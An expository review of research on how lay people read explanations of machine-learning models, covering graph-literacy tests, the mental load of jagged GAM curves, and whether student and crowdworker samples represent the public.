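Standard graph tests cover the general skills with questions about ordinary data. To screen participants for a study of model explanations, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), had to supplement such a test with their own questions about comparing several charts and working out the effect of changing a feature.

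*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in CUE, its account of how people understand explanations. CUE divides understanding into perceiving the parts of a display, mentally processing them and interpreting what they imply about the model. Processing depends on visualization knowledge, such as what axes and colours stand for, while interpretation depends on domain knowledge, which the paper defines to include knowledge of the explanation algorithm, the model and the data. By this account, the loan applicant who reads −0.9 correctly but doesn't know that the model adds such values together has the visualization knowledge and lacks part of the domain knowledge.

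Their experiment is a weak test of the idea, though. In March 2025, 455 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each looked at 16 photographs that a model had classified. A heatmap on each photograph coloured the areas that had influenced the model, in one of three colour schemes, and participants judged whether the model was right. They were correct 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their confidence averaged 73%, and 87% had reported at least some experience with explainable AI. The 78 participants with impaired vision, most of them colour-blind, reported more effort and less confidence than the others but were no less accurate. A colour scheme designed for colour-blind people did not eliminate the differences in effort and confidence.

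Labarta and colleagues conclude that the results support CUE, because the display affected how people experienced the early stages. But when nearly everyone is guessing, poor vision can hardly lower the scores. The experiment also used self-rated confidence to represent the middle stage. It did not test what participants knew about heatmaps or about the model, so it did not separate the effects of these two kinds of knowledge, though the distinction is still useful.

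*Model Literacy* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It tests people on PCA and t-SNE, two methods that compress data with many features into a two-dimensional scatterplot. Its questionnaire has five questions on reading scatterplots, ten on how the two methods work and twenty that require applying this knowledge to a plot. On the questions about the methods, participants averaged 68% for PCA and 71% for t-SNE. One t-SNE question tests whether people wrongly assume that two clusters far apart on the plot are equally far apart in the original data. t-SNE does not preserve long distances, but a good reader of ordinary scatterplots would make this mistake because distance is meaningful in those plots. PCA and t-SNE don't explain a model's predictions, but the problem is the same when someone reads a curve showing a feature's effect on the prediction as showing its effect in the world.

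Readers also seem to have trouble with baselines. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, the loan experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, participants named the parts of each display that were most and least helpful for understanding the model. They named the base value as least helpful 52 times and as most helpful 16 times. They may have understood the base value but not needed it, because the waterfall and force plots already showed the final prediction without any adding up. But someone who ignores the base value can't check how the contributions lead to that prediction. The ELI5 display complicates this further because its contributions add up to a score that isn't a probability.

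The way a plot shows the sign of a contribution can also confuse people. According to Kaufman and colleagues, some people found it counterintuitive that SHAP's plots use red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones. A bigger bar ordinarily suggests more of something good, and one participant in Abdul and colleagues' study was confused by negative bars because "increasing" a feature meant moving further in the negative direction.

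Holding other features fixed becomes harder when the model has interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a kind of GAM that can give a feature several curves and selects one based on the values of other features. For example, debt might have one curve for applicants with high incomes and another for everyone else. If an applicant's income moves her from one group to the other, her debt contribution can change even though her debt stays the same. In a study, 25 participants first received instructions on choosing the curve, reading the contribution and dealing with these jumps. They then answered five warm-up questions, and 83.2% of their answers were correct. This is encouraging, but they had just been taught the knowledge they needed to answer.

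Uncertainty bands cause a different problem, because readers can see that a band is wide without knowing what it measures. It may show how unsure the researcher is about the curve, how much applicants differ, or how unsure the model is about one prediction. In a small study of a plotting tool, *FINCH* (2025), people with a lot of machine-learning experience were confused at first because "uncertainty" has several meanings. One of them took the band for the uncertainty of the model's prediction. They had even more trouble with how the tool showed interactions. Lay readers will probably also need help with what a band stands for, since experienced users did, but the study did not include any lay readers.

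### Bars or curves?

Different displays require different skills, so their ranking can change with the question. Two large studies illustrate this.

One is Kaufman and colleagues' comparison of six displays. About three-quarters of the participants across the whole project described themselves as beginners in machine learning or as having no knowledge of it. The model used five features, and all the displays presented the features in the same order of importance, so that differences in the scores would come from the design. The average comprehension scores for all six were:

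| Display | What people see | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars, a table of features and the model's probabilities | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | One arrow per feature, leading to the prediction | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | The same arrows on a single row | 38.7 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | One graph per feature, showing how the output changes | 23.9 |
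| Anchors | An if-then rule with examples | 23.0 |

Participants did much better with the four displays that show contributions directly than with the two that require inferring them, even though a tutorial taught participants how to infer contributions from ceteris-paribus profiles.

In a follow-up experiment, Kaufman and colleagues tested whether participants had difficulty with the ceteris-paribus profiles because they had to infer the contributions. They added the model's output and each feature's contribution to the profiles, which participants could see by moving the mouse over the plot. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Since the underlying plot was the same, inferring the contributions was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

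But the questions also favoured some displays. Two of the three were about the importance and direction of features, which a bar chart of contributions shows almost directly. Ceteris-paribus profiles instead show what would happen if one feature changed. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are not designed to convey importance, and say they could not ask questions that the attribution displays gave no information about.

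Abdul and colleagues did ask participants about changes. They explained a model of Boston house prices with up to 12 features. One group saw a simple linear model drawn as a lollipop chart, in which the position of the dot at the end of each line shows how much the price changes per unit of the feature. Another saw a GAM drawn as a grid of line graphs. A third saw COGAM, a compromise between the two that keeps curves where they add the most accuracy, turns other relationships into lollipops and drops the least useful features.

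Participants studied their explanation and then tried to redraw it from memory. Later they saw it again and answered questions such as how much the price would change if a feature went from a to b. They read the lollipops and COGAM faster than the full GAM and remembered them better. But on the questions about changes, they made the smallest errors with the full GAM, larger ones with COGAM and the largest with the lollipops.

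The skills involved explain this result. With a line graph, a person reads the heights at a and b and subtracts, whereas a lollipop requires subtracting a from b and multiplying the difference by the weight. One participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math". The line graphs were harder to take in as a whole, but they did not require the multiplication.

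So people did better with bars when they had to say which feature mattered most, and better with curves when they had to work out a change. A lender explaining a refusal might prefer bars for the reasons and curves for advice on what to change. The comparison between the studies is loose, since they used different models, charts and participants. Abdul and colleagues' paper counts 398 participants, but its three groups add up to 381, and it contradicts itself on which version people found easiest to understand. The scores on the questions about changes are better evidence than the ease ratings.

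Those scores also come from people who are unusually good at reading graphs. Participants had to get at least 80% on the extended graph test, and only 398 of the 1,858 workers who attempted the survey passed. In an earlier study by the same team, which measured reading times, 305 of 1,318 passed. For someone who can't reliably read two heights from a curve, the difficulty of reading the full GAM might outweigh the benefit of not having to multiply.

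### Jagged curves and mental effort

Two curves can require the same skills to read but different amounts of effort. To predict the effort, Abdul and colleagues counted visual chunks, the stretches of a curve between changes of direction. A line that rises, falls and rises again has three. The idea comes from psychological research in which people took longer to understand graphs with more changes of direction.

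Kruschel and colleagues tested several such measures in 2024. They recruited 83 people through Prolific and gave them five line-graph questions from a standard visualization test. Only the 57 who answered all five correctly could continue. The researchers had fitted three kinds of GAM to 20 real datasets to generate 1,120 shape plots, and chose 144 that varied widely in appearance. They removed the labels and context and standardized the axes so that participants would react to the curve's shape rather than its subject.

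After some practice at reading values, participants ranked plots by mental effort, chose the more demanding of two plots and rated single plots from 1 to 9. Kruschel and colleagues turned the best predictor of the ratings, the number of peaks and troughs (which they call kinks), into a formula:

load = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks).

A curve without kinks gets a predicted load of 1.7. Four kinks give 3.9, six give 4.4 and fifty give 7.1. Because of the logarithm, each further kink adds less, from almost a point for the first to about a tenth of a point for the twelfth. The formula accounts for 86.4% of the variation in the plots' average ratings (R² = 0.864). In a preliminary analysis, more participants misread values on plots with a higher predicted load, so the ratings seem to reflect more than dislike of untidy curves.

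Kruschel and colleagues averaged the ratings of at least 12 people for each plot and fitted the formula to the averages, so the 86.4% explained by kinks applies to average ratings, not to how hard a given person finds a plot. Averaging removes most of the differences between people. Suppose one person rates three increasingly jagged plots 3, 3 and 3, and another rates them 3, 5 and 7. The averages are 3, 4 and 5, which lie on a straight line. A formula could predict them exactly, even though jaggedness made no difference to one person and a large difference to the other.

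The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. The averages have a variance of about 2.7, of which the formula explains about 2.4. If individual ratings of the same plot typically differed from its average by 2 points, they would add another 4 to the variance. The formula would then explain 2.4 out of 6.7, or about 35% of the variation in individual ratings. The 2-point difference is an assumption, but it seems reasonable on a nine-point scale.

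The other tasks also show that people disagreed. The formula's order of difficulty had an average correlation of 0.755 with participants' own rankings, but the standard deviation was 0.341, so it must have matched some rankings poorly. Even the participants' ratings, averaged across the group, failed to predict 17.5% of their choices between two plots. Abdul and colleagues' model of reading times, fitted to individual people, had an R² of only 0.34, although it included age and memory of the explanation as well as the number and type of graphs. Time and rated effort are different measures, so averaging isn't the only possible reason for the lower figure.

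Kruschel and colleagues warn that expertise, knowledge of the subject and working memory could change the link between a curve's appearance and the effort of reading it. They also note that they tested one plot at a time, so participants did not have to combine several. Their formula is a reasonable way to choose between two versions of a curve for people who read line graphs well. Testing whether extra kinks add more effort for weak graph readers than for strong ones would require ratings from weak readers, analysed separately.

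## How is graph literacy measured, and how common is it?

To apply a result from students to the public, a researcher needs to know how well both groups read graphs. Health researchers, psychologists and computer scientists have built tests of this skill, but for purposes other than explaining machine-learning models. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (Varona, Bonilla and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 374 papers and listed 15 tests. The review found no agreed definition of visualization literacy. Some researchers mean only reading charts, while others include drawing and criticizing them. Most of the tests cover only reading.

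### The main tests

Much of the health research uses the Graph Literacy Scale, which Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2011) developed in *Graph Literacy* to measure how well people understand common medical charts. It has 13 questions at the three levels that Friel and colleagues described: four on reading the data, four on reading between the data and five on reading beyond the data. *Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students* (2025) describes some of them. In one, people estimate the percentage of cancer deaths due to lung cancer from a pie chart where the correct slice is a quarter of the pie, or 25%. In the next, they add up the slices for three diseases. In one question at the highest level, they project a line chart into the future. The test takes about nine minutes. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero tried it on 60 younger and 60 older people in a laboratory, then gave it to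 national samples of 495 Germans and 492 Americans aged 25 to 69.

The full test takes nine minutes, which is too long for many surveys. In *Using the Short Graph Literacy Scale to Predict Precursors of Health Behavior*, Okan, Janssen and colleagues (2019) therefore cut it to four questions that take about three minutes. One uses the pie chart, and the others use a bar chart, a line chart and an icon array, which is a grid of small symbols that each stand for a person. They chose the questions using data from 51 young adults in Berlin, who had also answered 16 harder questions about charts whose appearance conflicted with their labels. Scores on the short and full tests correlate at 0.90, partly because the same four answers count towards both scores.

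The quickest option is to ask people how good they are at reading graphs. *Measuring Graph Literacy without a Test* (Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and colleagues, 2016) describes a scale of five questions, chosen from 45 that six experts wrote. People rate from 1 to 6 how good they are at tasks such as working with bar charts or working out the difference between two bars. The questions take under a minute and provoke fewer negative feelings than a test, which matters in a clinic.

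The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT; Lee, Kim and Kwon, 2016) covers more kinds of chart. It has 53 questions on 12 charts, including a line chart, a histogram, a scatterplot and a map. People read values, find the highest or lowest point, make comparisons and judge trends. For example, they might see a line chart of prices over a year and have to say in which month the price peaked. *Mini-VLAT* (Pandey and Ottley, 2023) shortens the test to 12 questions, one for each chart.

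The Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations (CALVI) tests whether people can avoid being misled by charts. Ge, Cui and Kay wrote 45 questions that contain something misleading and 15 ordinary ones. For example, a bar chart's axis might start at 50 instead of 0, which makes a small difference look large. This skill matters for shape plots too. If a lender's software stretches every curve to fill its own panel, a feature that hardly affects the prediction can look as important as debt, unless the applicant compares the numbers on the axes.

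### How well does the public score?

People in Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's national samples answered an average of 9.4 of the 13 questions correctly in Germany and 9.3 in the United States, or about 72% in both countries. Okan and colleagues report that the same people averaged 2.0 in Germany and 2.2 in the United States on the four questions in the short version, or 50% and 55%, which means they got about 80% of the other nine right. The short version's questions are harder, so we can't learn much about the public's graph literacy from a percentage score without knowing how hard the questions were.

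Galesic and Garcia-Retamero reported that about a third of the population in both countries had both low graph literacy and low numeracy (skill with numbers). The total share with low graph literacy must be at least that large, and is probably larger. Claims that up to a third of people lack basic graph skills seem to come from the same study, so they probably understate the share.

The word "low" is also a problem. According to Okan and colleagues, an earlier analysis of these samples divided people at the median score on each test, so "low" meant roughly the bottom half. If the 2011 figure uses the same division, it mostly reflects the correlation between the two tests. With no correlation, a quarter of people would be in the bottom half on both. With a perfect correlation, half would. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share in the bottom half on both tests is

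1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π,

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. A correlation of 0.5 gives exactly one third. The figure would then be the same in a country of excellent graph readers and a country of terrible ones.

In the earlier invented example, the plot beat the text for the public only if more than about 57% of them were strong graph readers. We can't check this by splitting people at the median score, because that puts about half of any population in each group. The researcher has to set the cut-off some other way, such as at the score where people start to understand the plot.

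The cutoff for a strong score can determine whether the plot or the text seems better for the public. If scores followed a bell curve with the American average of 9.3 and standard deviation of 2.9, 61% of people would get 9 or more answers correct, 47% would get 10 or more and 34% would get 11 or more. These shares are only approximate, because real scores bunch towards the top. A researcher who set the cutoff at 9 would conclude that the plot was better, because most people would reach it. With a cutoff of 10, fewer than half would, and the researcher would conclude that the text was better.

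### Education, income and numeracy

People with more education tend to score higher on the 13-question test, but the link is stronger in the United States than in Germany. Tufts Medicine's online summaries of the test, *Graph Literacy Scale* and *Graph Literacy Scale (German)*, give correlations of 0.54 for the United States and 0.29 for Germany. Squaring these correlations shows that education accounts for about 29% of the variation in American scores and 8% in German ones. This is another reason not to use education as a substitute for graph-literacy scores, especially in Germany.

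Okan and colleagues also studied 835 Americans aged 30 to 65 who exercised less than national guidelines recommend. They deliberately recruited many people with little formal education, and 46% had never been to college. The average score was again 2.2 out of 4. People with more education or higher incomes scored higher. Men scored slightly higher than women, and age made no difference.

Graph literacy overlaps only moderately with numeracy. Scores on the four-question test correlated at 0.29 with a basic numeracy test and 0.38 with an advanced one. In the American national sample, García-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer found that people who were poor with numbers but good with graphs benefited most from visual aids for medical risks. A graph test alone would therefore fail to identify some of the people who can read a shape plot's curve but struggle with its numbers.

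### How American adults read one chart

More recently, Rice, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested a larger part of the public on a more complicated chart. For *Measuring Real-World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics*, they surveyed 3,176 American adults through a panel run by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. NORC samples households at random, so the panel represents the public much better than volunteers would, although the study included only people who answered online.

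The chart broke down older men and women by age and by whether they lived with others, alone, or in a nursing home or similar institution. About a third of participants saw it as a stacked bar chart, a third as stacked bars extending left and right from a centre line, and a third as a line chart. Participants first ticked which of five statements the chart supported, such as that more than half of men aged 70 to 79 lived with others. They then estimated four percentages. Rice and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within five percentage points of the true value.

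People who saw the line chart were best at estimating values, with odds of a correct estimate about 32% higher than with stacked bars. They were slightly worse at judging the statements, most of which required comparing several groups. The line chart was also the only one with grid lines and percentage labels on the axis, which probably helped people read values, so the result is only weak evidence that lines are better than bars for estimating values. It is still another case in which the best format depends on the question.

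Education made a modest difference after Rice and colleagues adjusted for age, income and other characteristics. On the value questions, people with a postgraduate or professional degree had 31% higher odds of being correct than people who had not finished high school. If the less educated group got 60% right, for example, the more educated group would get about 66% right. People with incomes of at least $100,000 had a similar advantage over people with less than $30,000, and someone with both advantages would get about 72% right. People aged 60 or over had about 21% lower odds than people under 30, and people using phones or tablets also did worse than people using computers. The difference between devices may reflect who uses them as well as the smaller screen, but it still matters for a lender whose customers will open a plot on their phones.

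These adjusted figures may understate the differences between groups, because Rice and colleagues also adjusted for speeding (averaging five seconds or less per question). About 22% of people (686) sped through the statements, compared with 4% (141) on the value questions that followed. Tiredness would have led to more speeding on the later questions. People with less education and lower incomes were more likely to speed, and Rice and colleagues suspect that some of them were frustrated by the harder questions. If so, people sped partly because they found the chart difficult, and adjusting for speeding removes some of the difference that education makes.

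The format also makes low skill hard to see. Participants ticked the statements they thought were true, and an unticked statement counted as an answer of "false". Two of the five statements were false, so someone who ignored the chart and ticked nothing would get 40% right. These two statements had the highest accuracy with all three charts. Some participants had probably worked out that they were false, but others had just not ticked them.

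Rice and colleagues found that age mattered, but Okan and colleagues found that it did not. Rice and colleagues included people over 65 and used a busier chart, and either could explain the difference. Both studies used only a few questions. Neither study shows what share of American adults could read a shape plot, but Rice and colleagues' line-chart results are the closer evidence.

### What makes a graph question hard?

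Researchers could use existing tests to estimate how the public would do with explanation plots if the type of chart and task predicted how hard a question is. In *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations*, Verma and Fan (2025) investigated whether they do, using 230 questions from five tests. They recruited 503 Americans through Prolific and analysed the answers of 426, after excluding 77 who failed a warm-up of school-level questions or quit early. Each participant answered 46 questions, with up to a minute for each.

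| Test | Questions used | Made for | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wainer (1980) | 32 | Children aged about 8 to 11 | 78% |
| Boy and others (2014) | 72 | Comparing bar charts, line graphs and scatterplots | 69% |
| VLAT | 53 | General chart reading | 64% |
| Graph Literacy Scale | 13 | Medical charts | 62% |
| CALVI | 60 | Misleading charts | 41% |

Misleading charts were by far the hardest. Participants scored only moderately above the 28% that guessing would have given on CALVI. Someone can score well on an ordinary graph literacy test and still be easily misled by a chart.

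The result for the Graph Literacy Scale is lower than the 72% in Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's national samples. This doesn't necessarily mean that Verma and Fan's participants were worse at reading graphs. In the original test, people type a number for nine of the questions. Verma and Fan made these multiple-choice and used the most common answers from an earlier study as the options, which therefore included common mistakes. They also added the time limit. With only 13 questions, the average has a wide margin of error too, from 48% to 75%.

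Questions that required finding a single value were easiest, with 71% correct on average. The average was 60% for questions that required judging a trend or other statistical pattern, and 51% for questions that required arithmetic. Readers may therefore struggle with explanations that require them to add up values. However, Verma and Fan caution that the arithmetic questions in these tests may be harder for reasons other than the arithmetic, such as their wording or answer choices.

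The type of chart, the type of task and the test that a question came from together explained only 13% of the variation in participants' performance. Letting the effect of the task differ between tests raised this to 16%. When Verma and Fan divided the participants into two halves, the questions that one half found hard were nearly always hard for the other half too (R² = 0.91), so chance can't explain the remaining variation. Something else about the questions makes them hard, but nobody has yet identified it. Showing the same data in a table instead of a chart made no clear difference on average.

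A researcher can't assume that people who did well on ordinary line charts will understand a shape plot, even though both show lines on a pair of axes. Questions about the same type of chart can differ greatly in difficulty.

### What can a score support?

A graph literacy test may be too easy for people who read graphs well. On the 13-question scale, an American one standard deviation above the average gets about 12 questions right, which leaves almost no room to measure anyone better. When Garcia-Retamero and colleagues gave the scale to 400 online workers, the average score was 10.3 and scores bunched near the top, which is a ceiling effect. Two people who both score 13 may differ greatly in how well they would cope with a dozen jagged curves, and a study that used the scale to look for such a difference among students could easily miss it.

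Short tests have the additional problem that luck has a large effect on each score. Researchers often measure a test's consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when people who get one question right also tend to get the others right. For k questions with an average correlation of r between them,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In Okan and colleagues' data, the four questions had an average correlation of 0.21, which gives an alpha of about 0.52, close to the 0.53 they reported. A test would need about 15 such questions to reach 0.80. In *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* (2023), the alpha for the same four questions was only 0.33. Okan and colleagues regard a low alpha as normal for a test that deliberately covers different charts and skills, and alpha can indeed underestimate the reliability of such a test. Still, four questions are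 too few to give anyone a precise score.

If the reliability is 0.53, the typical error in a person's score is 1.12 × √(1 − 0.53), or about 0.8 of a question. Someone whose long-run average would be 2 out of 4 could easily score 1 or 3. If a researcher split people into strong and weak readers at the median and then retested them with four different but equally good questions, roughly a third would change groups, assuming bell-shaped scores. The errors mostly cancel out in the average of 500 people, so the short test is good enough for comparing large groups, but it is a bad way to decide who may take part in a study.

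Unreliable scores also make moderators harder to detect. Suppose the true correlation between graph literacy and understanding a shape plot is 0.5. If the graph literacy test has a reliability of 0.53, a researcher would on average observe a correlation of 0.5 × √0.53 = 0.36, even with a perfect measure of understanding. If its reliability is 0.33, the observed correlation would average 0.29. A small study that found no significant correlation with the four-question test would be weak evidence that graph literacy doesn't matter.

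The self-report scale is much more consistent, with an alpha of 0.91, but that doesn't make it accurate, because its five questions are so similar that someone who overrates herself on one will probably overrate herself on all of them. Among the online workers Garcia-Retamero and colleagues studied, self-ratings had a correlation of only 0.35 with scores on the 13-question test, about the same as the 0.33 that Kaufman and colleagues found between people's self-rated and tested understanding of explanations. The correlation was higher, at about 0.58, among 172 Spanish undergraduates.

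Self-ratings still predicted fairly well who would understand a separate set of health graphs. The quarter of online workers with the lowest self-ratings answered 48% of the questions correctly, and the quarter with the highest answered 62%. When the researchers grouped people by their scores on the 13-question test instead, the figures were 48% and 65%. The self-report scale is therefore a reasonable way to compare groups when there is only a minute for it in a survey. It is riskier when the groups differ in confidence as well as skill. For example, if students rate themselves more generously than other people do, the scale will exaggerate their advantage.

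A test can also miss the skill a researcher cares about. Varona and colleagues describe a study by Hedayati and Kay, who interviewed university students before and after a visualization course. The students became better at reasoning about charts from the designer's point of view, but their VLAT scores didn't improve significantly. In another study in the review, experts who took the Mini-VLAT said the limit of 25 seconds per question stressed them. Their scores may partly reflect how well they cope with time pressure, which matters little to a lender whose applicants can look at a plot for as long as they like.

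Even the choice between two respected tests can matter. It was unclear how far such tests measure the same skills, so Brockbank, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared the 13-question scale with the VLAT in *Evaluating convergence between two data visualization literacy assessments*.

For research on explanations, the largest gap is that none of the 15 tests Varona and colleagues list covers explanations of machine-learning models. There also seems to be no standard test from 2025 or 2026 for shape plots or feature attributions. The closest are Abdul and colleagues' screening questions and the questionnaire in *Model Literacy*. Someone could score high on a general test and still lack the knowledge about models that these plots require.

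A general test could still be a useful predictor. Pandey and Ottley found that people with higher Mini-VLAT scores were also better at learning to read parallel coordinate plots, an unfamiliar chart that draws each row of data as a line across several vertical axes. The same may be true of shape plots, at least for the graph-reading part of the task. Researchers have also written separate tests for parallel coordinate plots and treemaps, so a test for shape plots looks feasible. It could reuse ordinary line-chart questions and add others about summing contributions, reading log-odds and recognizing what you can't conclude from a curve. Comparing scores on the two kinds of question would show how many good graph readers still misunderstand the model.

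## Can students and online workers stand in for the public?

Most user studies of explanations involve lay people, usually recruited from universities or from websites that offer small paid tasks. Recruiting this way is quick and cheap, but it doesn't give a random sample of the public. A claim about the public therefore depends on whether students and online workers resemble everyone else in ways that affect how they read an explanation.

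### Who takes part and what researchers claim

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers from January 2012 to July 2022 that asked people about explanations of automated decisions. In 152 of them, the intended users were only lay people, and most of those studies recruited through crowdsourcing sites such as Mechanical Turk.

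Peters and Carman sorted the papers by how broadly the authors stated their conclusions. A paper was "restricted" if its claims were limited to the people tested or to a named group, by using qualifiers such as "US users" or the past tense. It was "unrestricted" if the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion included a claim about users, people or humans in general, or presented a result as true across times, cultures or settings. One such claim was enough, even if the authors were more careful elsewhere, because authors revise a paper many times and could have removed it. Peters and Carman reworded one unrestricted example, which begins "People prefer", as a restricted claim that begins "Participants preferred".

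By this rule, 150 of the 220 papers (68.2%) had unrestricted conclusions. Researchers gave no reason for their sample size in 194 papers (88.2%). In 107 of the 152 lay-user studies (70.4%), Peters and Carman found no sign that researchers had checked whether participants had a technical background, yet 84 of those 107 papers had unrestricted conclusions. People who know about AI respond to explanations differently from people who don't, so a study of "lay users" that includes an unknown number of programmers is hard to interpret.

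A paper is labeled "unrestricted" if it contains even one broad sentence, so a paper with one loose sentence in its abstract and a page of limitations gets the same label as one that generalizes throughout. Two outside raters applied the rule to a quarter of the papers and mostly agreed with the original labels, so the rule is reliable, but only in the sense that different people apply it in the same way. Under this rule, 68.2% of the papers are unrestricted, but the share whose authors would defend their broad sentences if challenged is probably smaller.

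Peters and Carman also tested whether papers with broad claims had larger samples. Among the 126 purely quantitative papers, the difference was not significant (p = .061), but it became significant when they excluded the nine that had not been peer-reviewed (p = .027). The published figures imply that an unrestricted paper picked at random had a larger sample than a restricted one about 62% of the time in the full set and 65% of the time in the peer-reviewed set, where 50% would mean no link. The association was weak in both sets, so the two results don't really conflict. The appendix with the second result also mistakenly counts 36 peer-reviewed papers that justified their sample size, when only 26 papers in the whole review did.

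A larger sample would not make these claims much more reliable, because large samples can be homogeneous, as Peters and Carman recognize. The lack of checks on participants' backgrounds is a more serious problem, because without them readers cannot tell who the participants were.

All of these papers tested people, which most papers on explainable AI do not. Suh and colleagues' 2025 audit found human tests in only 0.7% of papers in the field. Even among the 237 on-topic papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned users or human evaluation, 109 had no test with people. The 0.7% is surely too low, because Peters and Carman had found 220 user studies by the middle of 2022, while Suh and colleagues found only 128 in a search that ran longer. The two reviews used different criteria, but Suh and colleagues' keyword search must have missed many studies. They also cite Nauta and colleagues' survey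 of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. Even at that higher rate, the evidence about any one kind of explanation usually comes from a few studies, so it matters a good deal whom those studies tested.

### The same graph tests for two groups

The best evidence on whether students read graphs like other people comes from Brockbank and colleagues. They recruited 726 students from the study pool of the University of California, San Diego, with an average age of 21, and 450 adults from Prolific, with an average age of 45. The Prolific group was representative of the United States by age, sex and ethnicity. After removing people who didn't finish or had technical problems, they had 714 students and 399 other adults. Everyone took two standard tests, the 13-question Graph Literacy Scale and the 53-question VLAT, in random order and without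 a time limit.

The students did worse than the Prolific group, answering an average of 73.9% of the 66 questions correctly, compared with 78.6%. Critics of student samples usually fear the opposite, which was also the assumption in the invented example with the shape plot and the text.

The questions had nearly the same order of difficulty for students and Prolific participants. The correlation between the share of students and the share of Prolific participants who got each question right was 0.96. But at least one group's average score would have misled a researcher who wanted to know the public's average.

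Mathematics training doesn't explain why the students scored lower. Brockbank and colleagues asked participants whether they had taken high-school-level courses in algebra, calculus and statistics. People who had taken more of these courses scored higher, and the link was about as strong in both groups.

| Courses taken | Students | Prolific group | Predicted score, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
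| None | 1% | 10% | 65.1% |
| One | 6% | 34% | 72.5% |
| Two | 20% | 29% | 75.9% |
| Three | 72% | 27% | 77.1% |

The students had far more training. If courses were all that mattered, the students would have scored about 2.4 points higher, based on the figures in the table. They scored 4.7 points lower, so something else made a difference of about 7 points. One possible explanation is effort, because a Prolific worker who answers carelessly risks losing the payment, while a student in a study pool may just want to finish the session. Older adults have also had more years of seeing charts at work and in the news. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

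Another possibility is that the Prolific group was better at graphs than the public it was supposed to represent. Matching a sample on age, sex and ethnicity does not match it on education, income or skill. On the 13-question scale, the two groups together averaged 80.4%, well above the 72% that Galesic and Garcia-Retamero found in a national sample of Americans. If the students had averaged only 72%, the Prolific group would have needed to average about 95%, which is very unlikely given how small the gap between the groups was on both tests together. So the students probably beat the national average too. The comparison is rough, because the studies were more than ten years apart and the national sample included only people aged 25 to 69. Still, it suggests that students read graphs less well than practised online volunteers but better than the public.

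The correlation of 0.96 suggests that a student sample can be used to rank explanations, but the ranking is less reliable when two explanations are close. Suppose the scores on different questions have a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. A question's score in one group would then typically differ by 20 × √(1 − 0.96²) = 5.6 points from the score predicted from the other group. If students find one question 20 points easier than another, the order would reverse in the other group less than 1% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time if the gap is 5 points. Some of the 5.6 points is sampling error, so true reversals would be rarer.

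Some charts were also harder than others in both groups, but the differences were larger in the Prolific group, which Brockbank and colleagues suggest was more diverse. If the choice of display also matters less to students when the displays are explanations, a study of students could correctly identify the better one and still underestimate how much the choice matters to other people.

Assuming that the same order of difficulty holds for a new kind of chart is riskier. Scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.56, so the tests measure partly different things. Brockbank and colleagues also used a statistical procedure to look for groups of questions that the same people tended to get wrong. They found four underlying factors, which predicted people's mistakes much better than the type of chart or question did. One factor seemed to reflect scatterplots and bubble charts, but the researchers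 could not say what the others reflected. This fits Verma and Fan's results, and it means that a student sample's order of difficulty is a guide only to the questions in the test.

### The dispute over convenience samples

Social scientists have argued for decades about convenience samples, which consist of whoever is easy to recruit, and there is some evidence against relying on students. In 2001, the marketing researcher Robert Peterson collected earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) covering 65 relationships that researchers had measured in both students and other adults. The effects often differed in size and sometimes in direction. He found no pattern that predicted which results would carry over, so he advised repeating student studies with other adults before generalizing. In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan extended the criticism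 to the Western, educated populations that psychologists mostly study, which they argued are often unusual even in basic matters such as visual perception.

Druckman and Kam reply that an unusual sample distorts an effect only if the sample is unusual in a characteristic that moderates the effect. Comparisons like Peterson's also have a weakness. Studies of students and studies of other adults often use different materials and procedures, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to who took part.

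A more convincing test is to run the same experiment twice, changing only the participants. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) repeated 20 experiments on a convenience sample from Mechanical Turk and on national probability samples, which are drawn at random from the population. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.75, according to Coppock's *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*.

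Mechanical Turk workers differ from the American public in many ways, so the close agreement between the results is surprising. In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) investigated two possible reasons. The treatments may have had much the same effect on nearly everyone, in which case it hardly matters who takes part. Or people may have responded differently, but in ways unrelated to whether they worked on Mechanical Turk.

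Researchers analysed 27 experiments, each run with identical procedures on a national sample and on Mechanical Turk, for a total of 101,745 responses. They estimated the effects separately for 16 overlapping groups defined by age, sex, education, race, party and ideology. Effects for the same group differed significantly between the two samples in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15%, which is more than the 5% expected by chance. However, no group showed significant effects in opposite directions in the two samples.

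The main evidence came from comparing groups within each experiment. If people of different ages or levels of education had responded differently, the groups with the largest effects in the national sample should also have had the largest effects on Mechanical Turk, but they mostly didn't. The effects in the groups were so close to the experiment's average that their order was largely noise. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the samples agreed because the treatments affected most people alike. They also warn that their groups were crude and often small, so they could have missed some differences.

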